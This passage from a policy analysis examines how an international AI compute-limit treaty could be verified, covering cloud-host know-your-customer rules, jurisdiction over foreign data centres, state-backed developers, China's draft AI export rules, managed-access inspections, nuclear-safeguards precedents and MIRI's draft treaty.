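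In practice the rule is a know-your-customer requirement for data centres abroad, because a host can't apply it without finding out who ultimately owns each large customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to review their customer checks, and suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

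All four measures target only foreign customers, whereas Heim and colleagues wanted hosts to check American labs too. The United States has been building a system to deny China computing power, but a treaty would need hosts to report on both countries' developers by the same standard. The record-keeping could serve either purpose, but Chinese officials have good reason to see it as directed against China.

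### Do hyperscalers bear most of the burden?

Hyperscalers seem likely to bear most of the burden, since inspectors would come to their buildings. They would have to provide escorts, cover equipment, retrieve records and sometimes stop work in a hall. Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) says the technology industry expects higher compliance costs from stricter identity checks and monitoring.

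However, much of this cost is small for a hyperscaler, which already keeps the most useful records and escorts visitors. It can also raise its prices. Leaks would cause larger losses, mainly for the tenants. In the four-lab example, the host loses part of the $40 million only if its tenants sue it or leave. They might well leave if a competitor in another country offered the same chips without inspections, so an agreement that covered only some countries would hurt the hosts in those countries more than a global agreement would.

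The opposite claim is that hyperscalers would gain, partly because size spreads the cost. If identity checks cost every host $5 million a year, that would be 0.005% of revenue for a host that earns $100 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. This uneven burden was a serious concern because the 2024 proposal applied to all American cloud companies and all their foreign customers. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) described most of the trade group's members as small or medium-sized businesses.

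A high threshold would remove most of that problem. A web-hosting company with no AI chips can't train a leading model, so it wouldn't need to do anything. Medium-sized AI clouds would still be at a disadvantage, since they are large enough to fall under the rule but much smaller than Amazon.

The November rule is clearer evidence that a regulation can favour large American hosts. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts shipments to companies based in the United States if the seller reports them. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for chips that Microsoft could install in Malaysia without one.

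Hyperscalers might also learn about their rivals. Google already knows how many of its chips Anthropic rents and for how long, so it would learn nothing from a duty to report those numbers. But if Anthropic also had to tell Google what each large run was for, Google would learn about a competitor's plans before the public did. The concern predates any treaty. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs, and a year later its staff reported that these partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lack.

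This advantage depends on how the agreement routes information, and it is fairly easy to avoid. The tenant could send its declaration straight to the Verifier, while the host sent only chip counts, hours and power readings. The Verifier would compare them without the host ever seeing the declaration. That design provides somewhat less assurance, because the host's engineers are the most likely to notice that a declaration makes no sense.

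A hyperscaler's advantage as a developer is harder to remove. When hosts do the checking, Google checks Anthropic's runs on its chips, but Google's own runs have no outside host to check them. Unless inspectors visit Google more often to compensate, an independent lab would face stricter checks than the hyperscaler it competes with.

### Data centres abroad

A data centre may stand in one country, belong to a company from another and serve a tenant from a third. Suppose an American hyperscaler runs a site in Malaysia and rents part of it to a Chinese lab. Malaysia decides who may enter the country and the building. The United States controls the chips, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 it can order the hyperscaler to hand over data stored abroad. China can forbid the lab to disclose its work, and a 2017 law obliges Chinese companies to help the state's intelligence services.

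Each government could block a different part of an inspection, and each could misuse an inspection. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, so a Chinese lab would have reason to fear what an American host might pass on to the US government. Even US allies have had similar concerns. The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy.

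An agreement would have to settle who the Prover is. If each state answers for its own developers, China has to account for the Malaysian run but can't grant access to the data centre. If each state answers for its own territory, Malaysia has to join an agreement between two larger powers, and so does every other country with a big enough data centre. A third option is to make the government of the data centre's owner responsible, which would put the United States in the odd position of answering for a Chinese lab.

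*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests a compromise for allies: the host reports to the government of the tenant's country, which shares some of the information. This fails between rivals, because Washington would depend on Beijing to say whether a Chinese lab had broken the rule. It might be better for the host to send the same chip-hour records to both governments at once, so that neither could alter them unnoticed.

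There is some precedent for checks on foreign sites. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, created an authorisation that lets trusted data centres abroad receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The Bureau expects companies in the wider programme to accept visits from American officials. The companies agree because they want the chips, which gives the Verifier leverage it wouldn't have over a lab that already has enough.

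The November rule may reduce some of that leverage. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions through data centres in third countries. Hosts that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If they can't, those customers will probably move to smaller providers or to data centres in China. An American-owned host in Malaysia could have told a Verifier how many chips a Chinese lab was using, but once the lab moves to China, the Verifier will have to get that information from there.

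## State-backed developers: military work, state secrets and the power to refuse

When a Chinese lab moves its training from Malaysia to Inner Mongolia, only the Chinese government can decide whether a foreign inspector gets in. Every government can refuse inspectors on its own territory, and it has most reason to do so when the developer works for it. Much of what such developers would lose from inspection is classified, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from treaties, domestic laws, a dispute over who may audit Chinese companies, and export rules that China proposed in October 2026.

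### Four links to a government

A government can own a developer, fund it, direct it by law, or hire it for defence and intelligence work.

| Link | Examples | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | China Telecom; Sberbank, the Russian bank behind the GigaChat models | Choose the managers |
| Funding | The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi; the South Korean project behind A.X K2 | Set conditions or stop paying |
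| Legal direction | Chinese companies under the 2017 intelligence law; American companies under the Defense Production Act | Order certain work or demand information |
| Defence or intelligence contracts | OpenAI and Google in the United States; Mistral in France | Classify the work it pays for |

A small formal link can give a government a lot of influence. In 2021 a Chinese state entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a board seat. Publicly funded developers can also be open. The Swiss public consortium mentioned in Mozilla's survey published its weights, data and code, so it keeps less secret than most private labs do.

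In the United States, many of the secrets arise from government contracts. Microsoft said in May 2024 that it had installed GPT-4 in a cloud cut off from the internet for American intelligence agencies. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified information. All three companies sell mostly to ordinary customers, but an inspector checking their models at these government sites would be dealing with a state-backed developer.

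A company with a government contract can still refuse some of the government's demands. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse its government in public.

Ownership and legal direction matter to a Verifier mainly because they affect who can refuse an inspector entry. Contracts also matter, since they determine which rooms and machines hold secrets.

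### What there is to hide

The most obvious secret is how soldiers and spies use a model. A rival who saw a log of an intelligence agency's questions would learn what the agency is looking for and what it doesn't yet know. Monitoring use after release is therefore the most dangerous check for this kind of work. Counting the chips in the building would reveal almost nothing about the questions.

Classified training data also makes model testing riskier, because language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text. A tester with only chat access can extract little secret information from an ordinary commercial model, but a model trained on intelligence reports might output passages from them.

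Governments also guard the location and capacity of their sites, and China's capacity is unusually hard to map. *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 动察Beating, estimates that Chinese companies could use the equivalent of about a million H100 chips abroad, roughly three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. The American rule of 19 November is pushing that work back to China. Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million lease on Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and hubs in a state programme for moving computing to China's west are preparing to host more training. A site planned for Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia would draw 800 megawatts. If private labs end up in these hubs, their machines may be closer to the government's own than they were in rented data centres in Malaysia.

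Some developers also need to hide where their chips came from. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At the per-chip speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, 140,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks, so a Verifier would have to count smuggled chips.

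China could lose its supply of smuggled chips if American inspectors counted them. If inspectors recorded a chip's serial number, Nvidia's sales records might lead investigators to the middleman, and Washington could close the route. Inspectors could instead attach their own numbered tags and leave the serial numbers covered. The tags would stop a state from showing the same chips at two sites. But without serial numbers, the Verifier couldn't match the chips with Nvidia's sales to work out how many are missing, and would lose one of its better ways to find a hidden site.

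China may also prefer not to show how well its own chips work. 动察Beating reports that DeepSeek ran the later training of V4-Pro on about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. A rerun check on such a cluster could reveal its real speed and failure rate, which American officials could use to judge whether their export controls are working.

### Lost sales and lost security

A commercial lab mostly fears losing customers to a rival, while a leak from a military laboratory could help an enemy defeat the weapon it is working on. The loss, L in the exposure formula, can then be so large that exposure stays high even when p, the probability of a leak, is tiny. Suppose a check has a 5% chance of leaking a lab's $1 billion recipe, and a 0.5% chance of revealing a military weakness that a government would pay $100 billion to keep secret. The lab's exposure is $50 million and the government's is $500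 million, although the government's leak is ten times less likely. These dollar values are invented, and governments rarely put a price on military secrets. If they judge by the worst case, as Daley expects, they will be even more reluctant to accept checks.

This contrast is weaker for companies that do both kinds of work. China Telecom and Sberbank have private shareholders and millions of customers. Most of OpenAI's exposure would be commercial, despite its defence contract.

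The more important difference is that no higher authority can order a government to cooperate with an inspection. The US government may accept a risk to OpenAI's training recipe for the sake of a treaty, because OpenAI's shareholders would bear most of the loss. If an inspection puts the government's own secrets at risk, the government is in effect both the Prover and the owner of the secret. The solution for hyperscalers was a domestic law that compels hosts to provide information, but a government that writes such a law can also exempt itself.

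The United States has already claimed the power to refuse inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and gives the inspected state no right to refuse. But the law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the treaty lets the President deny any inspection that may threaten national security.

A dispute over company audits shows that China has been willing to compromise on state secrecy, but only up to a point. For years Beijing kept American regulators from examining the files of auditors in China, partly on grounds of state secrecy. A 2020 US law threatened to remove the affected companies from American stock exchanges. In August 2022 five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks later the two governments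 reached an agreement, and American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, where they chose which audits to examine and saw the complete files.

The five companies blamed low trading volumes and the cost of a New York listing. The timing suggests that they left to keep their files away from the inspectors, but this is an inference. Private companies such as Alibaba, which needed American investors more, stayed. An AI treaty might divide Chinese developers in the same way, with commercial labs accepting inspectors for access to foreign markets and the most sensitive developers giving up those markets. A company that leaves a stock exchange no longer has to satisfy the exchange's inspectors, but the treaty would still need to cover a military laboratory that gave up foreign customers, because the laboratory could still train a dangerous model.

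State control can also make inspection easier. A government that owns a developer can order it to admit inspectors, whereas a private American company could demand a warrant or sue.

### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). An annex gives the detailed limits, and Rong Zhihui went through it in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) for the magazine South Reviews.

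| Technology or activity | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Banned from export |
| High-performance agents mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure | Banned from export |
| Large models trained on "important data" | Licence |
| Core technology of models that took at least 10^26 operations, have at least 2 trillion weights, or rank in the global top ten | Licence |
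| Installing a restricted model abroad | Licence, automatic in some lower-risk cases |
| Publishing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Technology already in the public domain | Outside the rules |
| Foreign use of restricted models through an API, website or app | Outside the rules |

China's 2021 Data Security Law defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods, or major public interests. Important data is a lower tier. The state broadcaster's account 玉渊谭天 explains in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that the data rules apply to models of any size. A small model trained on military maps could therefore face a ban, while a much larger one trained on public web pages would need only a licence or face no restriction.

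Of the three thresholds, the one for computation may catch the fewest models. Kimi K3 is above the 2 trillion limit on weights, but with about 104 billion of them active it would have needed

10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14

or 160 trillion training tokens, to reach 10^26 operations. That is more than three times as many as DeepSeek reported for V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro is below the limit on weights, but South Reviews places it in the global top ten. The ranking test is the hardest for a company to plan around, because a model can enter or leave the top ten when a competitor releases something.

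Most of the best-known Chinese models would not need the licence in practice because their developers publish the weights. South Reviews says the public-domain exclusion covers V4-Pro and the open versions of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed and has more than 2 trillion weights. China would therefore mainly restrict what closed frontier labs keep private, along with anything tied to sensitive data or customers.

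For other cases, the ministry's spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Online access is therefore exempt, because the weights stay on the developer's machines. A company that installs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad can get an automatic licence.

The final rules could be stricter. In July, officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so.

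Public comments closed on 15 November. By early December the ministries appeared not to have published a final catalogue, so the bans and licences were still proposals. But a temporary duty to register was already in force and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must tell the commerce ministry who will receive it, in which country and for what purpose. The ministry said companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, the finance site 金融界 reported on 16 October.

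DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week, and went on to publish models and license them abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so the registrations opened no new market. But they established that even a private lab reports to the state before publishing a model for free download.

### Would the rules keep inspectors out?

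The announcement doesn't mention foreign inspectors, so any claim about whether it covers inspections is an inference. MOFCOM lists three kinds of export that companies must register: a transfer of ownership, a licence for use abroad, and a change of control to a foreign owner. An inspection is none of these. But a fourth item covers any other case the ministry specifies, so officials could add inspections without rewriting the rules.

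If the spokesperson's test applied to inspections, the result would depend on where the check takes place. Counting chips inside China would not move technology abroad. A foreign institute could probably test a restricted model through an API, as any customer could. Sending the weights to a trusted cluster in Singapore for a rerun check would almost certainly count as an export. It would need a licence if the model was trained on important data, and would be illegal if the model was trained on core data. The same rerun on a cluster inside China might be allowed, provided only a yes-or-no result left the country.

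An inspector who reads training code in Beijing and flies home is a harder case, because the inspector leaves with knowledge of how the model works but no files. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a Chinese inspector in California could face a similar obstacle.

Older Chinese laws may matter more than the draft. The Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty inspectorate may not count as a law enforcement body, but a company would be unwise to rely on that. The state secrets law goes further, covering anything the government has classified. A Chinese company that admitted inspectors without permission would risk prosecution, even if it had nothing to hide.

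Beijing could still agree to inspections, because it writes the rules and can add an automatic licence for them, as it has already proposed for joint research abroad and work on international standards. 玉渊谭天 argues that objective thresholds require risk assessments that others can verify independently, and that testing a model for danger takes far fewer chips than training it. This is encouraging for tests of published models. But it also says in the same article that the rules should help officials identify and stop transfers that endanger national security, and an official could easily see an American inspection as such a transfer.

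### Why AI is hard to separate from its surroundings

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains why some technologies are much harder to inspect than others. Vaynman and Volpe note that nearly all military technology has civilian uses, yet states have still managed to limit some of it. They argue that the difference depends on a combination of two features.

The first feature is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors have to get closer and see more to detect cheating. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is used widely, inspectors who get close will also see many things unrelated to the agreement. A technology that is hard to distinguish and deeply integrated therefore needs intrusive inspection in the places where such inspection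 reveals most. Vaynman and Volpe rated modern weapons technologies on both features and found that the record of arms control broadly fits this pattern.

Either problem can be manageable alone. Military uranium enrichment is hard to distinguish from civilian enrichment, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But enrichment plants are few and separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors can watch them closely without learning much else. Large warships were deeply integrated into navies, but they were easy to tell apart from civilian ships.

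AI does badly on both. The same weights can summarise a contract or plan an air strike, and the same chips can serve a hospital and an intelligence agency on the same day. An inspector would have to read what users ask a model to establish that it isn't being used for military work, and that would include the requests of users who aren't doing any.

A limit of 10^26 operations on every training run can avoid part of the problem, because inspectors don't need to know whether a run is military. They only have to distinguish large training runs from other work, and power readings and traffic between machines can help with that. A ban on military AI would be far harder to verify. But the limit has to cover runs on military bases too, because if the agreement exempts them, inspectors will again have to decide what counts as military.

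### Managed access

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out these limits in unusual detail for challenge inspections. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off its computers. It may limit sample analysis to testing for chemicals on the treaty's lists. It may also ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of searching all of them. But a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

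These limits would reduce assurance more for AI than for chemicals. Inspectors can still find nerve agent in a laboratory's drain if its computers are logged off, but in a data centre they need to inspect the computers themselves. Covers are less of a problem, but they still make chip counts unreliable. A typical rack of H100 servers holds 32 chips, while a rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 system holds 72. An inspector who could count only covered racks wouldn't know whether 1,000 of them held 32,000 chips or 72,000. Measuring the racks' power use would help to identify the type, since the newer ones draw roughly three times as much.

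Choosing buildings at random has the same weakness as sampling segments in a rerun check. Suppose a site has 20 halls and inspectors may enter five at random. If forbidden training fills four halls, they have a 72% chance of entering at least one. If it fills only one, the chance is 25%. If the state can also declare four halls too sensitive to enter, it can put the training there and the chance falls to zero.

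The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows a state up to 108 hours (four and a half days) between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. Moving 10,000 chips in that time would be difficult, and satellites might detect the trucks, but stopping a training run and deleting the files would take minutes. A delay that barely affects a chip count could therefore ruin a check on what the chips were doing, unless the site had already handed over fingerprints of its records.

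It is unknown how well managed access works under real suspicion. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so experience with managed access comes from routine visits and practice runs.

### The national security exclusion

A government can also keep inspectors out of some places. An agreement between the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, in force since 2009, gives the agency more information and wider access. The agreement excludes "activities with direct national security significance" and the places and information associated with them. The United States had attached this condition to its safeguards offer as early as 1967. It decides for itself what the exclusion covers, and it can use managed access near the exclusion's boundary.

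The exclusion reduces assurance only slightly in the nuclear case because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes the United States as a nuclear-weapon state. Inspectors aren't there to find out whether it is building a bomb, so they don't miss a violation if they never see a weapons laboratory.

If an AI treaty limited all large training runs, a run at a site excluded from inspection could break it. If they ran as fast as Meta's, 20,000 H100s at one excluded site could complete two runs a year above a limit of 10^26 operations, and perfect inspections of every other data centre in the country would not detect them. China would presumably demand the same exclusion, so each side would have to trust the other about the developers it worries about most.

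A narrower exclusion could keep the work in a building secret while limiting how much computing can be done there. Inspectors might stay outside the fence and confirm only that the site's power supply can't exceed 10 megawatts. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the site could run roughly 7,100 of them, which would take more than 13 months to reach 10^26 operations. The state would reveal an upper bound on the site's capacity but not its actual capacity, its data or its work.

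The power limit would have to apply to all of a country's excluded sites together, since ten such sites linked by fast cables could finish in about 40 days. Inspectors would need to look for generators inside the fence. The agreement would also have to lower the limit as chips improved, because a chip three times as efficient would cut the 13 months to between four and five months.

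## Whether one rule for all burdens some developers more

Under a uniform rule, every developer has the same duty and is checked in the same way. Such a rule is easy to write, and no company can complain that a rival got better terms, but it could burden some developers far more than others. No developer has yet had to obey an international inspection rule for AI, so the evidence comes from a draft treaty, the history of nuclear inspections and calculations with invented numbers.

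The argument against uniform rules has four steps:

1. Different types of developer hold different secrets.
2. The same check therefore touches different secrets, depending on the developer.
3. So equal duties bring unequal losses.
4. Unequal losses are unfair, or make an agreement harder to reach.

The first step clearly holds for weights, which OpenAI mostly keeps private and DeepSeek publishes. It is weaker for training data, because the best-known open developers disclose about as little about their data sources as the best-known closed ones. Whether the second step holds depends on the check. A chip count, for example, requires the same information from every developer and no access to weights. The third step doesn't necessarily follow, since two different secrets can be equally valuable, and testing it requires going through the checks one at a time.

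### One rulebook applied to four types

Suppose every developer had to declare its large training runs, open its data centres for chip counts, submit samples of its training to be rerun as a check, let testers examine each model before release, and report how people use it afterwards. Each cell in the table below gives the secret the check could expose, the kind of loss that could follow, and whether the developer can meet the requirement.

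| Check | Closed frontier lab | Open-weight releaser | Hyperscaler | State-backed developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring large runs | Plans and unreleased models. Competitive loss. Can comply. | Plans for the next release. Competitive loss. Can comply. | Size and timing of tenants' runs. Competitive loss, mainly for tenants. Can report chip-hours but not a run's purpose. | Pace of government projects. Security loss. Can comply if the government agrees. |
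| Inspecting data centres | Chip numbers and expansion plans. Competitive loss. Needs its host's consent if it rents. | Chip numbers and expansion plans. Competitive loss. Needs its host's consent if it rents. | Building layout and tenants' chip numbers. Competitive and security loss. Can comply if a law overrides its contracts. | Location and capacity of sites. Security loss. The government can refuse. |
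| Rerun check | Weights, recipe and data. Competitive and legal loss. Can comply once secure equipment exists. | Recipe and data. Competitive and legal loss. Can comply once secure equipment exists. | Efficiency of its machines. Competitive loss. Can't supply tenants' weights or code. | Recipe and classified data. Security loss. Can comply only on machines its government trusts. |
| Testing before release | Abilities of an unreleased model. Competitive loss. Can comply. | Abilities of a model it will soon publish. Small competitive loss, unless the model fails. Can comply. | Nothing of its own. No direct loss. Can't supply tenants' models. | Military abilities and passages of classified text. Security loss. The government can refuse. |
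| Monitoring use | Customers' conversations. Legal loss and lost customers. Can comply. | Conversations on its own service. Legal loss. Can't monitor copies elsewhere. | Tenants' customer data. Legal loss and lost tenants. Can report machine use but not conversations. | Questions from soldiers and spies. Security loss. The government can refuse. |

Some of these duties are impossible to meet, however much a developer spends. The rule can easily fix the hyperscaler's problem by putting the duty on the tenant that holds the weights. But nobody has a complete log of how a downloaded model is used, so a monitoring duty that applied to everyone would amount to a ban on publishing weights.

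### Putting numbers on two of the checks

The exposure formula gives a rough comparison of developers that can comply. All the numbers below are invented. As before, *p* is the chance of a leak, *n* is the unpublished share and *L* is the full loss.

| Check | Developer | Secret | p | n | L | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Closed lab | Weights | 1% | 1 | $3 billion | $30 million |
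| Rerun | Closed lab | Recipe and data | 4% | 0.9 | $1 billion | $36 million |
| Rerun | Open-weight releaser | Recipe and data | 4% | 0.7 | $1 billion | $28 million |
| Rerun | Hyperscaler | Efficiency of its machines | 4% | 0.5 | $500 million | $10 million |
| Rerun | State-backed developer | Recipe and classified data | 1% | 1 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Chip count | Closed lab | Expansion plans | 10% | 0.5 | $400 million | $20 million |
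| Chip count | Open-weight releaser | Expansion plans | 10% | 0.5 | $200 million | $10 million |
| Chip count | Hyperscaler | Layout and energy contracts | 10% | 0.5 | $600 million | $30 million |
| Chip count | Hyperscaler | Plans of four tenants | 10% | 0.5 | $1.6 billion | $80 million |
| Chip count | State-backed developer | Location and capacity | 10% | 0.5 | $1 billion | $50 million |

The state-backed developer has the most to lose from the rerun check, followed by the closed lab, which could lose $66 million. The hyperscaler has the least to lose from that check but the most to lose from the chip count, at $110 million, although its tenants would bear most of that loss.

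The state-backed developer's rank depends heavily on the assumed value of its recipe and data. If it were a telephone company that had trained a customer-service chatbot on public web pages, and the loss from its recipe and data were $1 billion instead of $10 billion, its exposure in the rerun check would drop to $10 million, moving it from first place to joint last. The order of the closed lab and the open-weight releaser is less sensitive to the assumed values. The releaser's recipe and data would have to be worth about $2.4 billion, more than twice the closed lab's, for their exposures to be equal.

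Dollar totals also don't account for each developer's size. A loss of $66 million is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue of $81 billion. A loss of $28 million is 5.6% of annual revenue for an open-weight releaser with revenue of $500 million. Equal duties therefore cause unequal losses, but which type of developer loses most depends on the check, the work and the unit of comparison.

### When a larger burden is fair

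Nuclear inspectors spend more time at a uranium enrichment plant than at a university laboratory, and few people would call that unfair. A developer with the world's strongest models may likewise create more risk than one several months behind, and so deserve more checks. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five international security agreements and expect countries to accept transparency about AI roughly in proportion to the risk they see.

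However, the burden of verification doesn't always match the risk, because exposure depends on how much a developer keeps secret, which has little to do with how dangerous its model is. If two models are equally capable but only one can be downloaded, the closed lab has more to lose from a rerun check, yet the downloadable model may be more dangerous because its developer can't withdraw it. Risk therefore justifies more checks on the most capable models, whoever makes them, but not the extra exposure a lab bears just because it has kept its weights private.

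A lab that chose secrecy could reduce its exposure by publishing its model, but that would be a poor outcome if the model were dangerous.

Unequal burdens don't necessarily prevent agreement. If an agreement is worth $500 million to a lab and costs it $66 million, the lab should want it even if another developer pays only $28 million. The difference matters more if the two compete, since the one paying more may lose customers to the other. The outcome also depends on who can block the agreement. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. An industry can stop a treaty if its government has a veto and takes its side, while a small developer in a country with little influence probably can't.

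### The 1967 offer

Unequal inspection requirements nearly prevented agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty would let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Every other country that joined would have to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to all its civil nuclear sites, but the five would not.

In 1967 Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected, fearing that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage by disrupting plants and revealing trade secrets, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a US State Department history. DTRA's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a fact sheet from a Pentagon agency, describes the same complaint about competition.

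According to a once-secret account of the talks, which the U.S. Department of State (2018) released in full, the senior Italian diplomat Roberto Gaja worried that France might escape European controls and attract nuclear investment as a result. Canada's representative said his country would reconsider its objection to the discrimination if the United States and Britain publicly accepted inspections of their civil sites.

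On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to accept international safeguards on all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Italy's president immediately welcomed Johnson's announcement, and Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, saw it as an important move towards equal and mutual controls. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation considers the two offers instrumental in persuading the main industrial countries to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

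Four days after Johnson's speech, Italy still had reservations about all three drafts of the inspection article, and West Germany still wanted assurances that inspections would be reciprocal. Part of the dispute concerned the future of Euratom, a European body with its own inspectors, which the American offer did not address. The Soviet Union refused inspections at the time. According to the IAEA, it reached its own agreement only in 1985, four years after a French one took effect.

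Inspections never became equal either. The American agreement took effect in December 1980, more than ten years after the treaty. The United States listed over 200 eligible sites, and the agency initially chose three for full inspections. The United States and Britain together had as many such sites as all the states without nuclear weapons, so inspecting all of theirs would have doubled the agency's inspection budget.

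Hibbs (2013), in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, gives cost and low added value as the main reasons inspections in nuclear-weapon states stayed limited. He cites a 1996 estimate that covering all nuclear materials in eight nuclear-armed countries would take 35,000 inspector-days a year, compared with 8,200 for the agency's existing inspections. Some governments were still complaining about the inequality in 2013.

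The agency's method of choosing sites is more useful for AI. Australia, backed by Italy, Japan and West Germany, had proposed full inspections only at American and British plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition. Inspectors had to use the same procedures as at similar plants elsewhere and could not favour one American company over another in a similar position. By the end of 1984 the agency had selected every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, for either full inspections or a lighter duty to keep records and report. A West German fuel company could therefore see that its American competitors were in the system, even though most American sites had no routine inspections.

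An AI agreement could borrow this approach by using the same method on models that compete directly and checking the rest less often. But the precedent has a limit. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) points out that AI writers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civil programmes stay civil, whereas arms control treaties let rivals check limits on each other's weapons. Johnson's offer belonged to the IAEA's system, and a few inspections were enough to demonstrate fairness. A US-China agreement on AI would limit the American labs themselves, and China would learn almost nothing about their compliance from a few token visits.

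### A draft treaty with one set of limits

A more demanding design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist. The treaty's main limits would apply to every developer.

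| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Running more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Only in declared facilities, with continuous on-site verification |
| Training a model with more than 10^22 operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash took about 4.3 × 10^24 operations to train, more than four times the limit for a new model. Any leading developer, open or closed, would therefore lose the most from the ban itself. That loss isn't part of the burden of verification, which includes only losses caused by the checks, but it would probably dominate the negotiations.

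The checks on permitted training would still reveal a lot. Before a run of more than 10^22 operations, the developer would report all its training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would be at the site, and either side could withhold approval or demand changes. The code could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could also ask for checkpoints, including the finished model.

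The confidentiality terms are harder to reconcile. The technical body would have to protect commercial and state secrets, log access to training data and stop inspectors from removing data or storage devices. But it would also pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments without filtering. Under another article, parties will not gain access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. If that article takes priority, it protects the weights from the other government, but not reports or inspection results.

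A closed lab would have the most secrets at risk, because inspectors would see its code and data and could request its weights. The ban would make some of those secrets less valuable, since a rival that complied with the treaty couldn't use a better recipe to train a much larger model. A leak would do the most harm if it reached a rival that planned to cheat, because that rival could use the recipe to train such a model.

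An open-weight releaser would lose less from handing over checkpoints it intended to publish anyway. But it might have to stop publishing its methods, because the draft restricts research that makes general-purpose models much cheaper to train, and forbids publishing any such research that the technical body has prohibited. DeepSeek's technical reports include some research that makes models cheaper to train.

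Hyperscalers would do much of the daily work. They would have to supply a register of AI chips through their governments, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. But they might gain customers, since owners of small clusters could have to move their chips into larger data centres.

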